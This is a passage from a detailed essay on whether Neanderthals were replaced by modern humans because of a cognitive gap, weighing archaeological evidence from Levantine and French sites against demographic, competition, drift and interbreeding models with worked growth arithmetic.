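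They were more cautious about weapons, writing that modern humans may have had bows or spear-throwers before leaving Africa but that nobody had solid evidence of it.

Villa and Roebroeks concluded that the two records did not differ enough for inferiority to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. Vence's *Not So Different* quotes Villa as saying that the evidence for cognitive inferiority "is simply not there". Villa and Roebroeks prefer to explain the disappearance by small numbers, interbreeding and absorption, and compare it to the spread of farming. Farmers from the Near East displaced Europe's hunter-gatherers from about 7,500 years ago, and nobody attributes this to greater intelligence.

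### Objections to the review

Villa and Roebroeks mostly asked whether Neanderthals ever did a particular thing, so their review is much stronger evidence against a large gap in ability than against a small one. For example, about 60,000 years ago Neanderthals at Combe Grenal in France made bladelets (blades less than 4 centimetres long), which archaeologists once took as a mark of modern humans. Bladelets and their cores make up only 5 percent of the stone pieces there. Villa and Roebroeks conclude that the two groups differed in how often they made bladelets, not in whether they could. But if the groups differed slightly in ability, a difference in frequency is the most archaeologists could expect to see.

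Some of the evidence has also changed since 2014. Villa and Roebroeks credited Neanderthals with a layer of bladelets and tiny points at Mandrin in the Rhône valley, but a child's tooth from that layer later turned out to look modern human. Bachellerie, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *Châtelperronian cultural diversity at its western limits*, also doubt that the cut claws, feathers and shells from earlier Neanderthal sites were ornaments, because they say none has clear traces of such use. Their judgment seems too strict for the polished talons from Krapina, but it is fair for most of the others.

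The review is also a poor test of Klein's theory of a late change in the brain. If Klein is right, the two groups' records should look much the same until about 50,000 years ago, so only the last 10,000 of the 160,000 years that Villa and Roebroeks covered could provide evidence against his theory.

### Two peoples in the Levant

Archaeologists can compare the groups more closely in the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean, because both lived there among the same animals and the same kinds of stone. Modern humans lived at Skhul and Qafzeh between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. *The first Neanderthal remains from an open-air Middle Palaeolithic site* places Neanderthals in the southern Levant from about 80,000 to 55,000 years ago, and the region has no modern human fossils from most of that time. Any inborn advantage the earlier modern humans had did not keep them in the region.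 But a colder climate may have driven them out, so their disappearance does not show that they were less able than Neanderthals either.

Yossi Zaidner and colleagues (2025) compared the known sites with a new one, Tinshemet Cave in central Israel, whose layers are between 130,000 and 80,000 years old. They found the remains of at least five people, at least two of whom seem to have had graves. One skeleton lay on its side with the legs drawn up and the bones still joined. According to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (2025), the burial pits also contained stone tools, animal bones and lumps of ochre. The excavators collected more than 7,000 fragments of ochre. The Debrief reports that the ochre came from at least four sources, some more than 100 kilometres away.

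The toolmakers at Tinshemet used a version of the Levallois technique called centripetal, in which the knapper strikes flakes from all round the edge of the core towards its middle. Toolmakers at Skhul, Qafzeh, Tabun and Nesher Ramla also used it. IFLScience describes the Skhul and Qafzeh people as mostly like modern humans, those at Tabun as Neanderthals or their forerunners, and the Nesher Ramla remains as a mixture. Zaidner's team concludes that these groups met, learned from one another and came to share tools, hunting methods and burial customs.

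Nobody yet knows which group the Tinshemet people belonged to, so the site alone cannot show that both groups lived in the same way. For now, that argument depends on the less certain fossils from Tabun and Nesher Ramla. The shared tools could also have an explanation other than contact. *New insights into early MIS 5 lithic technological behavior in the Levant* (Prévost and Zaidner, 2020) notes that centripetal Levallois appeared in East Africa by 300,000 years ago and in the Levant by 130,000 years ago, and that researchers still disagree about whether the two have a common origin.

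Zaidner's team illustrated eight bodies from Skhul, Qafzeh and Tinshemet that all lay on the same side with bent legs. The anthropologist Hawks, in *Flexed burials on the right*, objects that the illustration omits at least three burials that do not fit the pattern. If people had laid bodies on either side at random, eight or more out of eleven would end up on the same side about 23 percent of the time. The legs may have been bent only to fit a small hole. Hawks thinks it matters more that people across the region buried their dead than how they arranged the bodies.

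A later comparison comes from a cave on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neanderthals lived there from 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and modern humans from 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. Both made Mousterian tools. *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* (Live Science, 2026) adds that both used the same local flint and hunted wild goats, deer and boar. Both also brought in shells of *Columbella rustica*, a sea snail too small to be worth eating. Some of the shells have holes, and heat changed the colour of one from the Neanderthal layers.

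Here the fossils do identify the inhabitants, although there are only a few teeth and part of a jaw. The continuity in tools and hunting is strong evidence that modern humans did not arrive with a superior way of life. The shells are weaker evidence of a shared custom, since the team found only 29 spanning about 30,000 years. In *Did our modern human ancestors and Neanderthals share a common culture?*, Baykara told Scientific American that the finding might force researchers to reconsider the two groups' cognitive capacities. That goes further than the evidence, because a modest difference in ability would not show in Mousterian tools or shell collecting.

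### Modern humans without an Upper Palaeolithic

The people at Üçağızlı II were still making Mousterian tools about 47,000 years ago. By then, *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 250,000 years, and people with skeletons much like ours for well over 100,000. Modern anatomy alone therefore cannot explain why the Upper Palaeolithic began so late.

One answer, proposed by Klein, is that a late genetic change altered the brain. Such a change would have had to reach the ancestors of everyone alive today. But the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoe-San peoples began to separate from those of other living people well over 100,000 years ago, long before Klein's proposed date. A later mutation could have spread between these populations through interbreeding, but only if they mixed often enough and the benefit was large. Experiments have not yet found a modern human gene variant with an effect that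 large.

The other explanation is that populations grew and met more often. A larger population has more inventors, and its skills are less likely to disappear when a few experts die. In Africa, beads, engraved eggshell and small blunted blades appeared long before 50,000 years ago and then became rare or vanished in some regions, which fits this explanation well but is not what a single permanent improvement in the brain would produce.

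Population growth also has problems as an explanation. Villa and Roebroeks report that the makers of the Still Bay and Howiesons Poort toolkits were no more numerous than other people of the Middle Stone Age, and may have been fewer. Evidently, not every burst of invention required a large population, though contact between groups may still have been necessary. It is also unclear why populations grew when they did, and a small gain in ability could be part of the reason. *Arrow heads at Obi-Rakhmat (Uzbekistan) 80 ka ago?* nevertheless favours a demographic explanation, and treats the start of the Upper Palaeolithic as a stage in the history of modern humans rather than the result of a biological difference.

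Population size and contact between groups explain the early African finds better than the late mutation Klein proposes. But both explanations imply that early modern humans had no marked cognitive advantage over Neanderthals. The mutation would have given them one only about 50,000 years ago, and if population size and contact are a sufficient explanation, they need never have had one.

### The pace of change after 50,000 years ago

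The two groups' records clearly diverge in the last 10,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared. By about 45,000 years ago, modern humans were making shell beads in Lebanon and pendants in Bulgaria. They had crossed open sea to reach Australia and were painting animals in Indonesia. Most Neanderthals at that time were still making Mousterian tools and left few ornaments.

Upper Palaeolithic toolkits in Europe also replaced one another faster than Neanderthal ones. The Aurignacian lasted roughly 10,000 years and the Gravettian somewhat less, compared with about 30,000 years for each of the Neanderthal toolkits in the table. But most of this faster change came after Neanderthals had disappeared, so nobody knows whether their toolkits would have started changing as quickly. Modern human toolkits did change faster before then, but only over a short period in which modern humans may already have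 been more numerous.

### Small points at Mandrin

Mandrin offers a more direct contrast, because Neanderthals lived there both before and after the layer with the modern human tooth formed. That layer is about 54,000 years old and contains many small, regular flint points, some less than 2 centimetres long. Laure Metz, Jason Lewis and Ludovic Slimak (2023) examined the points for impact damage and shot replicas for comparison. They concluded that the smallest were arrowheads. Points that small fit only thin, light shafts, which must be shot from a bow to fly fast enough to wound a large animal.

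*Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* accepts this interpretation and notes that similar points come from the earliest Upper Palaeolithic layers at Ksar Akil in Lebanon. If the interpretation is right, modern humans at Mandrin had bows, and Villa and Roebroeks' objection that there was no solid evidence of early bows no longer holds for Europe. But the link between the layer and modern humans depends heavily on one tooth, and Bachellerie and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether the tooth belongs with the tools.

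The Neanderthals who came back to Mandrin do not seem to have used bows. They may have found bows hard to make or use, or never seen one up close. They may also have known about bows and preferred their own weapons, as people sometimes do. In recent centuries, Aboriginal people in northern Australia traded with Torres Strait Islanders who had bows, but mostly kept their own spears and spear-throwers. Even with bows, modern humans did not hold on to the Rhône valley, and Neanderthals lived at Mandrin for thousands of years after them.

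### Slimak's case for a different mind

In *The Naked Neanderthal* (2023), Slimak, who directs the excavations at Mandrin, argues from the tools that Neanderthals thought differently from modern humans, but not less well. The modern humans' points at Mandrin are nearly identical, as if everyone followed the same model. Neanderthal tools, in his view, vary from one piece to the next because each maker responded to the particular stone. He describes Neanderthals as creative craftspeople and modern humans as strongly inclined to standardise what they made and did.

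This proposal avoids treating "different" as "less". Peeters and Zwart argue that researchers writing about Neanderthals tend to do this because they take living people as the measure of what is human. But a different way of thinking could still be a disadvantage in competition. For example, if shared norms helped modern humans cooperate with strangers, they could have had an advantage without having better memories or planning further ahead.

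The Levantine sites are a problem for Slimak's argument if he means that the difference was inborn. At Üçağızlı II, modern humans made the same kinds of tools as Neanderthals for about 12,000 years, so modern humans did not always make standardised points. Slimak called that cave "a very important discovery" in CP24's *Prehistoric cave discoveries hint at shared culture between Neanderthals and humans* (2026). He could answer that its occupants were unusual, and Kyoto University's *A common culture of cave dwellers* (2026) suggests that they may have been survivors of an earlier migration, but they were still modern humans. A difference in tradition explains the contrast at Mandrin at least as well as a cognitive difference does.

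### Who made the pendants at the Grotte du Renne

If Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, it would also count against Slimak's contrast, because its makers produced blades in series and wore pierced animal teeth as pendants. If Neanderthals invented the pendants themselves, Tattersall's claim that they did not think in symbols would be much harder to defend. The pendants would be much weaker evidence of symbolic thought if Neanderthals copied them from modern humans. If modern humans made the whole toolkit, it is not evidence about Neanderthals.

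André Leroi-Gourhan excavated the Grotte du Renne between 1949 and 1963. The three layers with the pendants and Neanderthal teeth lay between a Mousterian layer below and an Aurignacian one above. Critics think objects moved between the layers, so that Neanderthal remains from below ended up among modern human ornaments from above. In 2010, Thomas Higham's team obtained widely scattered radiocarbon dates from the Châtelperronian layers, which supported this view. Two years later, Jean-Jacques Hublin's team dated more bones and found that the dates were largely in the expected order.

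In 2016, Frido Welker and colleagues looked for human remains among bone fragments too small to identify by eye. They picked out the human pieces by their collagen, the main protein in bone, which differs slightly in chemical make-up between kinds of animal. Some of these pieces contained Neanderthal-type DNA. One skull fragment is between about 42,300 and 40,700 years old, which matches the Châtelperronian and is too young for the Mousterian layer below. At least one Neanderthal therefore died at the site during the Châtelperronian.

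*Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection* (Gicqueau, Schuh and colleagues, 2023) complicated the case by attributing a newborn's hip bone from the lowest Châtelperronian layer to an early modern human. The bone's three-dimensional shape fell slightly outside the range of 32 recent newborns but was clearly different from that of two Neanderthal newborns. Two Neanderthals are a very small sample, and one of their hip bones was damaged. The Châtelperronian bone is also undated, because it is very thin and earlier handling and treatment may have contaminated it.

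Gicqueau's team considered several explanations. The hip bone could have come down from the Aurignacian layer, which would leave Neanderthals as the makers of the Châtelperronian. Modern humans could instead have made the Châtelperronian, and all the Neanderthal remains could have come up from the Mousterian layer below. The team thinks this unlikely, because the Châtelperronian layers contain 38 identified Neanderthal remains and the Mousterian layer has only six. Or both groups could have used the cave, together or in turn, and made the same kinds of tools.

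Saint-Césaire in western France used to provide independent evidence that Neanderthals made Châtelperronian artifacts, because excavators found a Neanderthal skeleton there in 1979 in a layer they classed as Châtelperronian. A later study found that most of the tools in that layer were Mousterian and that nobody could reliably link the skeleton to the few Châtelperronian ones. Bachellerie and colleagues then dug beside the old trench and found about 30 pierced periwinkle shells and lumps of red and yellow pigment. These were concentrated in the same spots as the Châtelperronian tools, not the Mousterian ones. Similar beads come from sites of about the same age in Italy, Greece and the Levant, but not from earlier Neanderthal sites. The team thinks the makers were either modern humans or Neanderthals influenced by them, and that nobody can yet tell which.

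Neanderthals probably made at least some of the Châtelperronian tools, because they were living at the Grotte du Renne at the time. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* also assumes this in its model of the period, but acknowledges that the question is unresolved. Modern humans had reached central Europe more than 3,000 years before the Châtelperronian began at the cave, so even if Neanderthals made the pierced-tooth pendants, they may have got the idea from modern humans. Finding recent modern human ancestry in the DNA of the Neanderthals from the Grotte du Renne would show that the two groups had met, but not which group had the idea first.

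## How small an advantage could lead to replacement

Even a small difference in birth or death rates between two populations can add up over hundreds of generations. Researchers can therefore estimate how large an advantage modern humans would have needed to replace Neanderthals in the time available. But this estimate is of the difference in surviving children, and it doesn't show how large a difference in intelligence would have been needed to produce it.

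### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose two groups live in the same region, and one of them grows faster than the other by a fraction s in each generation. After g generations, the ratio between them has multiplied by about

e^(s × g)

where e is 2.718. Let modern humans start with one person for every ten Neanderthals and end with 99 for every one. The ratio rises from 0.1 to 99, a factor of 990, so s × g has to reach 6.9, the natural logarithm of 990. The overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years that Higham and colleagues estimated is 93 to 193 generations of 28 years. Dividing 6.9 by these numbers gives an advantage of 7.4 percent per generation for the shorter overlap and 3.6 percent for the longer one. At 2 percent, the same change would take nearly 10,000 years.

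These percentages amount to a small difference in family size. If Neanderthal couples raised an average of two children who lived to have children of their own, modern human couples would have needed to raise between 2.07 and 2.15. That is one extra child for every 14 couples if replacement was slow, and one for every six or seven if it was fast.

The result also depends on how many people each group had at the start, which nobody knows.

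| Modern humans to Neanderthals at the start | Advantage needed over 2,600 years | Advantage needed over 5,400 years | Time needed at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 9.9% | 4.8% | 12,900 years |
| 1 to 10 | 7.4% | 3.6% | 9,700 years |
| 1 to 1 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 6,400 years |
| 10 to 1 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 3,200 years |

A longer overlap would also reduce the advantage needed. If modern humans were spreading from the time they reached Ranis, about 47,500 years ago, they had some 7,500 years, and an advantage of 2.6 percent would have been enough from a starting ratio of 1 to 10. The formula also leaves out newcomers. Each band of modern humans that arrived from outside Europe raised the modern human share of the population without anyone having more children.

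### Models with a built-in advantage

In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1998), Flores used much the same arithmetic. He gave both groups the same birth rate and the same limited food supply, but gave modern humans a slightly lower death rate. For extinction to take 5,000 to 10,000 years, the death rates had to differ by only 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

This is too low because Flores defined the time to extinction as the time in which the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans falls by a factor of 2.7. If there were ten Neanderthals for every modern human at the start, there would still be almost four at the end. Going from that starting ratio to 99 modern humans for every Neanderthal would take 6.9 times as long. Doing so in the same time would require a difference in death rates 6.9 times as large, or about 2 to 5.5 percent.

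An earlier and better-known model seems to suggest the opposite. The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated in 1989 that Neanderthals could have died out in about 30 generations, or 1,000 years, if their mortality was 2 percent higher than that of modern humans. But a growth advantage of 2 percent per generation would not double the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals in that time. The advantage would have to be 23 percent to change the ratio by a factor of 990.

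Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the difference between mortality and growth. A higher risk of death compounds over a lifetime. If 2 percent more Neanderthals died every five years, about 11 percent fewer would live to 28, and if 2 percent more died every year, 43 percent fewer would. The 23 percent lies between these figures. So a 2 percent disadvantage can be slight or catastrophic, depending on how often it applies.

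Infant mortality is a special case because each person faces the risk only once. *Living on the edge* (Degioanni and colleagues, 2019) modelled a Neanderthal population without assuming any competition. A drop of 0.4 percent in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction in 10,000 years, and a drop of less than 1.5 percent did so in under 2,000. But according to Scimex's *Did declining fertility wipe out the Neanderthals?*, the team counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000 people, which some estimates give as the usual size of the whole Neanderthal population. If each generation were 1.5 percent smaller than the last, the population would shrink by about two-thirds in 2,000 years but would not disappear.

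The same model makes epidemics an unlikely explanation for the whole process. When the team cut infant survival by 10 percent to represent diseases caught from modern humans, the simulated Neanderthals vanished much faster than the archaeological record shows. Real Neanderthal groups also lived so far apart that an outbreak would probably have killed one group and spread no further.

Skeletons cannot show whether modern humans had lower mortality. Discover's *Short-Lived?* describes a study in which Erik Trinkaus compared the ages at death of adults in the two groups and found no particular advantage for modern humans. That rules out a large difference in adult lifespan. But if half of 100 skeletons belong to people who died before 40, the true share could be from about 40 to 60 percent, so a difference of 2 percent would be too small to detect.

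### Culture that feeds on itself

In these models the advantage stays constant. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, allowed it to grow. They added a "culture level" for each group to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model two species competing for the same resources. A group with more culture can get more food from the same land, so its population grows. A larger population has more inventors, which raises its culture level further.

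Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, developed the idea further by counting skilled people and letting both groups spread across a landscape. An example with invented numbers shows how the feedback works. Suppose a valley normally feeds 40 people, but can feed 100 if at least 30 of them have mastered a difficult skill. In the long run, half of any population has the skill:

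- A group of 40 has 20 skilled people, which is too few to raise the food supply, so it stays at 40.
- A group of 100 has 50 skilled people, more than it needs, so it stays at 100.

Both groups learn equally well and differ only in their histories. If they meet and compete for the same food, the larger group can push out the smaller. In a valley with enough food for 40 Neanderthals, 100 modern humans would leave nothing for the Neanderthals if each used more than 40 percent as much of that food as a Neanderthal would.

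Gilpin's team found that a smaller population could displace a larger one if the smaller population's culture level was high enough. A few well-equipped modern humans could therefore have begun to replace Neanderthals without being more intelligent.

In the model, a small difference in ability can also produce a large difference in numbers. Wakano and colleagues set the long-run share of skilled people at δ/(γ + δ), where δ is the rate at which unskilled people work out the skill on their own and γ is the rate at which skilled people lose it. The share is larger for better learners and for easier skills. In the valley, a group of 40 needs a share of 75 percent to have its 30 skilled people. At 74 percent it stays at 40, while at 76 percent it grows to 100. A slight gain in learning could therefore have let a population just below such a threshold grow much larger, but nobody knows whether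 any population was that close to one.

When the two groups in Wakano's model have equal abilities, modern humans can arrive in two waves. The first wave is sparse and has few skilled people, so it would leave little trace, and it lives alongside Neanderthals. The second comes when modern human numbers and skills have risen together, and it can push Neanderthals out. This resembles the sequence at Üçağızlı II, where modern humans made Mousterian tools for thousands of years before Upper Palaeolithic toolkits spread. But the model also allows several other outcomes, so the match with one cave is only modest support for it.

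*Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016), a news report on the first version, raises the question of why Neanderthals would not have copied the better methods. The question is fair because both versions leave out copying between the groups. If Neanderthals could learn a skill from their neighbours, the gap would tend to close instead of widening. The feedback works best for advantages that outsiders cannot easily copy, such as a large network of allies.

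### Migration without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether modern humans needed an advantage at all. In their model, Neanderthal bands fill Europe and the Levant while modern human bands fill Africa. At each step a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region takes over its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa moves north, where it has the same chance as any other band of taking over a vacant territory.

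In Kolodny and Feldman's model, modern humans always replace Neanderthals eventually if bands move only northwards. The number of bands of each kind in Europe rises and falls by chance. If modern human bands there drop to zero, more arrive, but once Neanderthal bands drop to zero, none are left anywhere to replace them. Modern humans still usually replace Neanderthals if bands can move both ways, provided that Africa has the larger population.

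Replacement in Kolodny and Feldman's model may be too slow to fit the time the two groups overlapped. For a Europe of 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject the model only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, but they assumed that the two groups coexisted for 12,000 years. By simple scaling, an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years would require each territory to change hands at least every 110 to 225 years. Studies of recent traditional societies, mostly farmers in much larger groups, found rates of 2 to 30 percent per generation, or roughly once in 90 to 1,400 years. The model therefore fits the shorter overlap only if territories changed hands fairly often. At the minimum rates, replacement would still have been faster than in about 95 percent of simulations, which is Kolodny and Feldman's cutoff for rejecting the model.

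*Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) tests chance against fitness in a model with 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern human bands in a line, so that the two groups compete only at the border. When a band there dies, the bands on either side compete for its place. If modern humans win half of these contests, each group has an even chance of taking over the whole line. If they win 51 percent, they take over about 88 percent of the time, and at 52 percent they almost always do.

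A very small advantage could therefore decide who replaced whom, but replacement would be slow. Shultz and colleagues assumed that a band lasted about 20 years. At that rate, replacement took 50,000 years by pure chance and 10,000 years when modern humans won 55 percent of contests. By the same reasoning, they would have to win 69 percent of contests to replace Neanderthals in 2,600 years, or 59 percent to do so in 5,400 years. These figures depend on the length of the line, since a line twice as long would take twice as long to cross with the same advantage. But they illustrate why geography matters. In the simple growth formula, everyone competes with everyone else, whereas in a real landscape most Neanderthals would have had no modern human neighbours for a long time.

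Shultz and colleagues have three other objections to the idea that modern humans replaced Neanderthals by chance. The first is that modern humans also replaced Denisovans and archaic groups in Africa, and that three results in the same direction would happen by luck only one time in eight. This count leaves out the Levant, where modern humans disappeared and Neanderthals lived afterwards, and Mandrin, where Neanderthals returned after a modern human occupation.

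Their second objection is that assuming one-way migration implicitly assumes an advantage, since something must explain why one group could enter the other's land but not the reverse. This is a good objection to models that exclude movement south. It is a weaker objection to explanations based on a larger African population, because Africa is very large and could have held more people even if they were no better at anything.

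The third is that if chance alone had moved the border, Neanderthals should sometimes have pushed deep into Africa, and nobody has found Neanderthal bones or tools there. Africans do carry a little Neanderthal DNA, but modern humans returning from Eurasia could have brought it. This absence of Neanderthals from Africa is probably the best evidence that more than chance was involved, although desert and unfamiliar diseases might also explain it.

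### Small populations and bad luck

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 for up to 10,000 years, with no modern humans in the model. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and ran the model in software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals.

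Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. Allee effects, the difficulties that animals or people face when there are too few of them, were more dangerous. In a thinly spread population, partners are hard to find, and there may be too few adults to hunt large game or help with children. Vaesen's team included only the effect on births. The share of women who give birth in a given year is

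0.33 × N / (N + A)

where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. With no effect, a woman has a child every three years. For a population of 1,000, every simulation ended in extinction once A reached 301. The share of women giving birth then falls from 0.33 to 0.25, or one child every four years. Recent hunter-gatherers have average intervals of 2.3 to 5.4 years, so this would not have been an unusual birth rate.

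But Neanderthals had lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years. If they had a 50 percent risk of dying out in every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 300,000 years would be about one in a billion. If the risk was 5 percent, the chance would be about one in five, but then it would be a strange coincidence that they died out within a few thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. Vaesen and colleagues answer that luck varies and that a scattered population can recover from many local losses. They also suggest that modern human bands settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another, making each group more likely to die out.

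This second answer is much better because it explains the timing. It also makes modern humans a cause of the extinction without assuming they were superior. The Meuse Neanderthals are some evidence against it, since they avoided mating with close relatives until near the end, but groups in other regions may have been more isolated.

Neanderthals had already gone through one replacement. Popular Archaeology's *Population dynamics of late Neanderthals* reports that Cosimo Posth and colleagues compared 10 new sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, with 49 older ones. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Study Tracks Genetic Lineages of Europe’s Last Neanderthals* (2026), several maternal lineages lived in Europe until about 65,000 years ago, when a single one from south-western France replaced them. The researchers think that the northern groups may have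 died out in the cold and that survivors from the south-west later spread across the continent. Nobody has proposed that these survivors were cleverer. The comparison with modern humans is imperfect, because the survivors may have moved into empty land, but it shows that one population can take over another's range because it happened to live in a better place.

### Replacement by interbreeding

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, propose that Neanderthals did not die out so much as blend into a larger population. Small groups of modern humans join Neanderthal communities at intervals and have children with them. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the breeding adults each time, then after j arrivals the remaining share of Neanderthal gene copies is

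(1 − χ)^j

Suppose that newcomers arrive every 50 years and make up one in 50 breeding adults each time. After about 260 arrivals, or 13,000 years, only half a percent of the gene copies would be Neanderthal. Amadei and colleagues find that replacement takes 10,000 to 30,000 years when newcomers make up between 0.8 and 8 percent of the breeding adults each time. For replacement to finish in 2,600 to 5,400 years with arrivals every 50 years, newcomers would have to make up about 5 to 10 percent.

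Neither group has an advantage in this model, but the population of each community stays constant, so every newcomer takes a Neanderthal's place. The supply of newcomers is unlimited, and too few Neanderthals move the other way to matter. The model shows how fast newcomers would dilute the Neanderthal population under these conditions, but it does not explain why the movement was so one-sided.

DNA from late Neanderthals is a more serious problem. If dilution was the main cause, the last Neanderthals should have had a great deal of modern human ancestry. Yet a late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had only about 2 percent, which is less than a Neanderthal who lived in Siberia's Altai mountains some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei's team acknowledges this and suggests that the late Neanderthals whose DNA survives came from isolated communities. That is possible, but nearly every late Neanderthal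 tested so far would have to come from such a community. Interbreeding certainly happened, but it looks more like a contributing cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance than the main one.

In 2020, Axel Timmermann, a climate scientist in South Korea, published a simulation that combined changing climate, migration, interbreeding and competition for food. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports that only strong competition, with modern humans considerably better at using the available food, could account for the Neanderthals' disappearance between about 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. Neither abrupt climate shifts nor interbreeding could account for it.

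Timmermann and Amadei's team reach different conclusions partly because they allow different amounts of time. A process that needs 10,000 years or more cannot explain a disappearance within about 5,000. Timmermann's result requires that Neanderthals and modern humans depended on much the same resources. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) support this assumption in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, where they combined site locations with climate simulations and found that the two groups exploited similar environments. Vaesen and colleagues regard the assumption as unproven, because recent hunter-gatherers often avoid competing with their neighbours.

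### From surviving children to intelligence

Timmermann's simulation depends on modern humans having a competitive advantage, but it doesn't show where that advantage came from. Archaeology Magazine's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* reports that he suggested better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems or higher birth rates. Only hunting techniques have much to do with thinking, and better techniques could reflect accumulated knowledge instead of cognitive ability.

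A group can be fitter, meaning it leaves more surviving children, for reasons unrelated to cognition. Neanderthals were heavily built and probably needed more food, so the same land would have supported fewer of them. Weaning children a few months earlier would have shortened the time between births. Shultz and colleagues point out that Neanderthals could have been more intelligent and still have been replaced by a population that reproduced slightly faster.

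Harmful mutations may have made Neanderthals much less fit than modern humans. Harris and Nielsen estimated that Neanderthals were 63 or 39 percent as fit, which Shultz's team converted into modern humans winning 61 or 72 percent of border contests. In the team's model of bands arranged in a line, with each band lasting 20 years, replacement would then take about 4,500 or 2,300 years, close to the observed range. In a fully mixed population it would take about 400 years or less. Harris and Nielsen's figures come from simulations, not counts of children, so the agreement may be luck. But mutations that mainly affected fertility or disease resistance could have been enough for replacement without any difference in intelligence.

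Schoenemann and colleagues estimate that the gap in cognitive ability was no more than 0.14 standard deviations (SD). According to Live Science, they doubt that such a small difference could have contributed meaningfully to the replacement, because Neanderthals disappeared so soon after modern humans arrived. Taub (2026), in *Neanderthals Didn’t Go Extinct Because Of Their Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that 2,600 to 5,400 years is too short for one group to eliminate another without a significant evolutionary advantage.

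To test this argument, one needs to know how much a gain in ability raises the number of surviving children:

growth advantage = gap in ability (in SDs) × extra growth per SD

Nobody has measured the last quantity for Neanderthals or early modern humans. But the growth formula gives the value needed for replacement if ability were the only cause and modern humans started with one person for every ten Neanderthals.

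| Gap in ability | Extra growth per SD needed over 5,400 years | Extra growth per SD needed over 2,600 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 SD | 26% | 53% |
| 0.23 SD | 16% | 32% |
| 1 SD | 3.6% | 7.4% |

With a gap of 0.14 SD, a population whose average ability was one SD higher would have to grow at least 26 percent faster in every generation. Its couples would have to raise about 2.6 children to adulthood for every two raised by other couples. That seems high, but not impossible for people who often lived close to starvation.

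Studies of living people do not show how much a cognitive advantage would increase a population's growth. In 2004 the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith reviewed five recent foraging societies and found that good hunters tended to have more surviving children. But hunting also depends on strength and practice, and some of these men may have had more children because they attracted more partners, which would not increase the number of children in the whole group. A cognitive advantage could also help a group more than it helps an individual. If one person in a hundred thinks of a better way to store meat, everyone else can copy it, and the whole group eats better in a hard winter.

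Schoenemann and colleagues are probably right that a gap of 0.14 SD did not cause the replacement alone, unless it set off a feedback like the one in Gilpin's model. Their doubt that it contributed meaningfully is harder to justify. Suppose other advantages gave modern humans 3.5 percent faster growth and greater ability added another 0.5 percent. Greater ability would then have played a real part by shortening the replacement from about 5,500 years to 4,800, although the replacement would have happened without it.

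Ogihara replies that a slight difference can matter over many generations, but the same arithmetic shows that a difference can still be too slight to lead to replacement. A growth advantage of 0.5 percent per generation, kept up for all 5,400 years, multiplies the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals by only 2.6. If there were ten Neanderthals for every modern human at the start, Neanderthals would still outnumber modern humans by almost four to one at the end.
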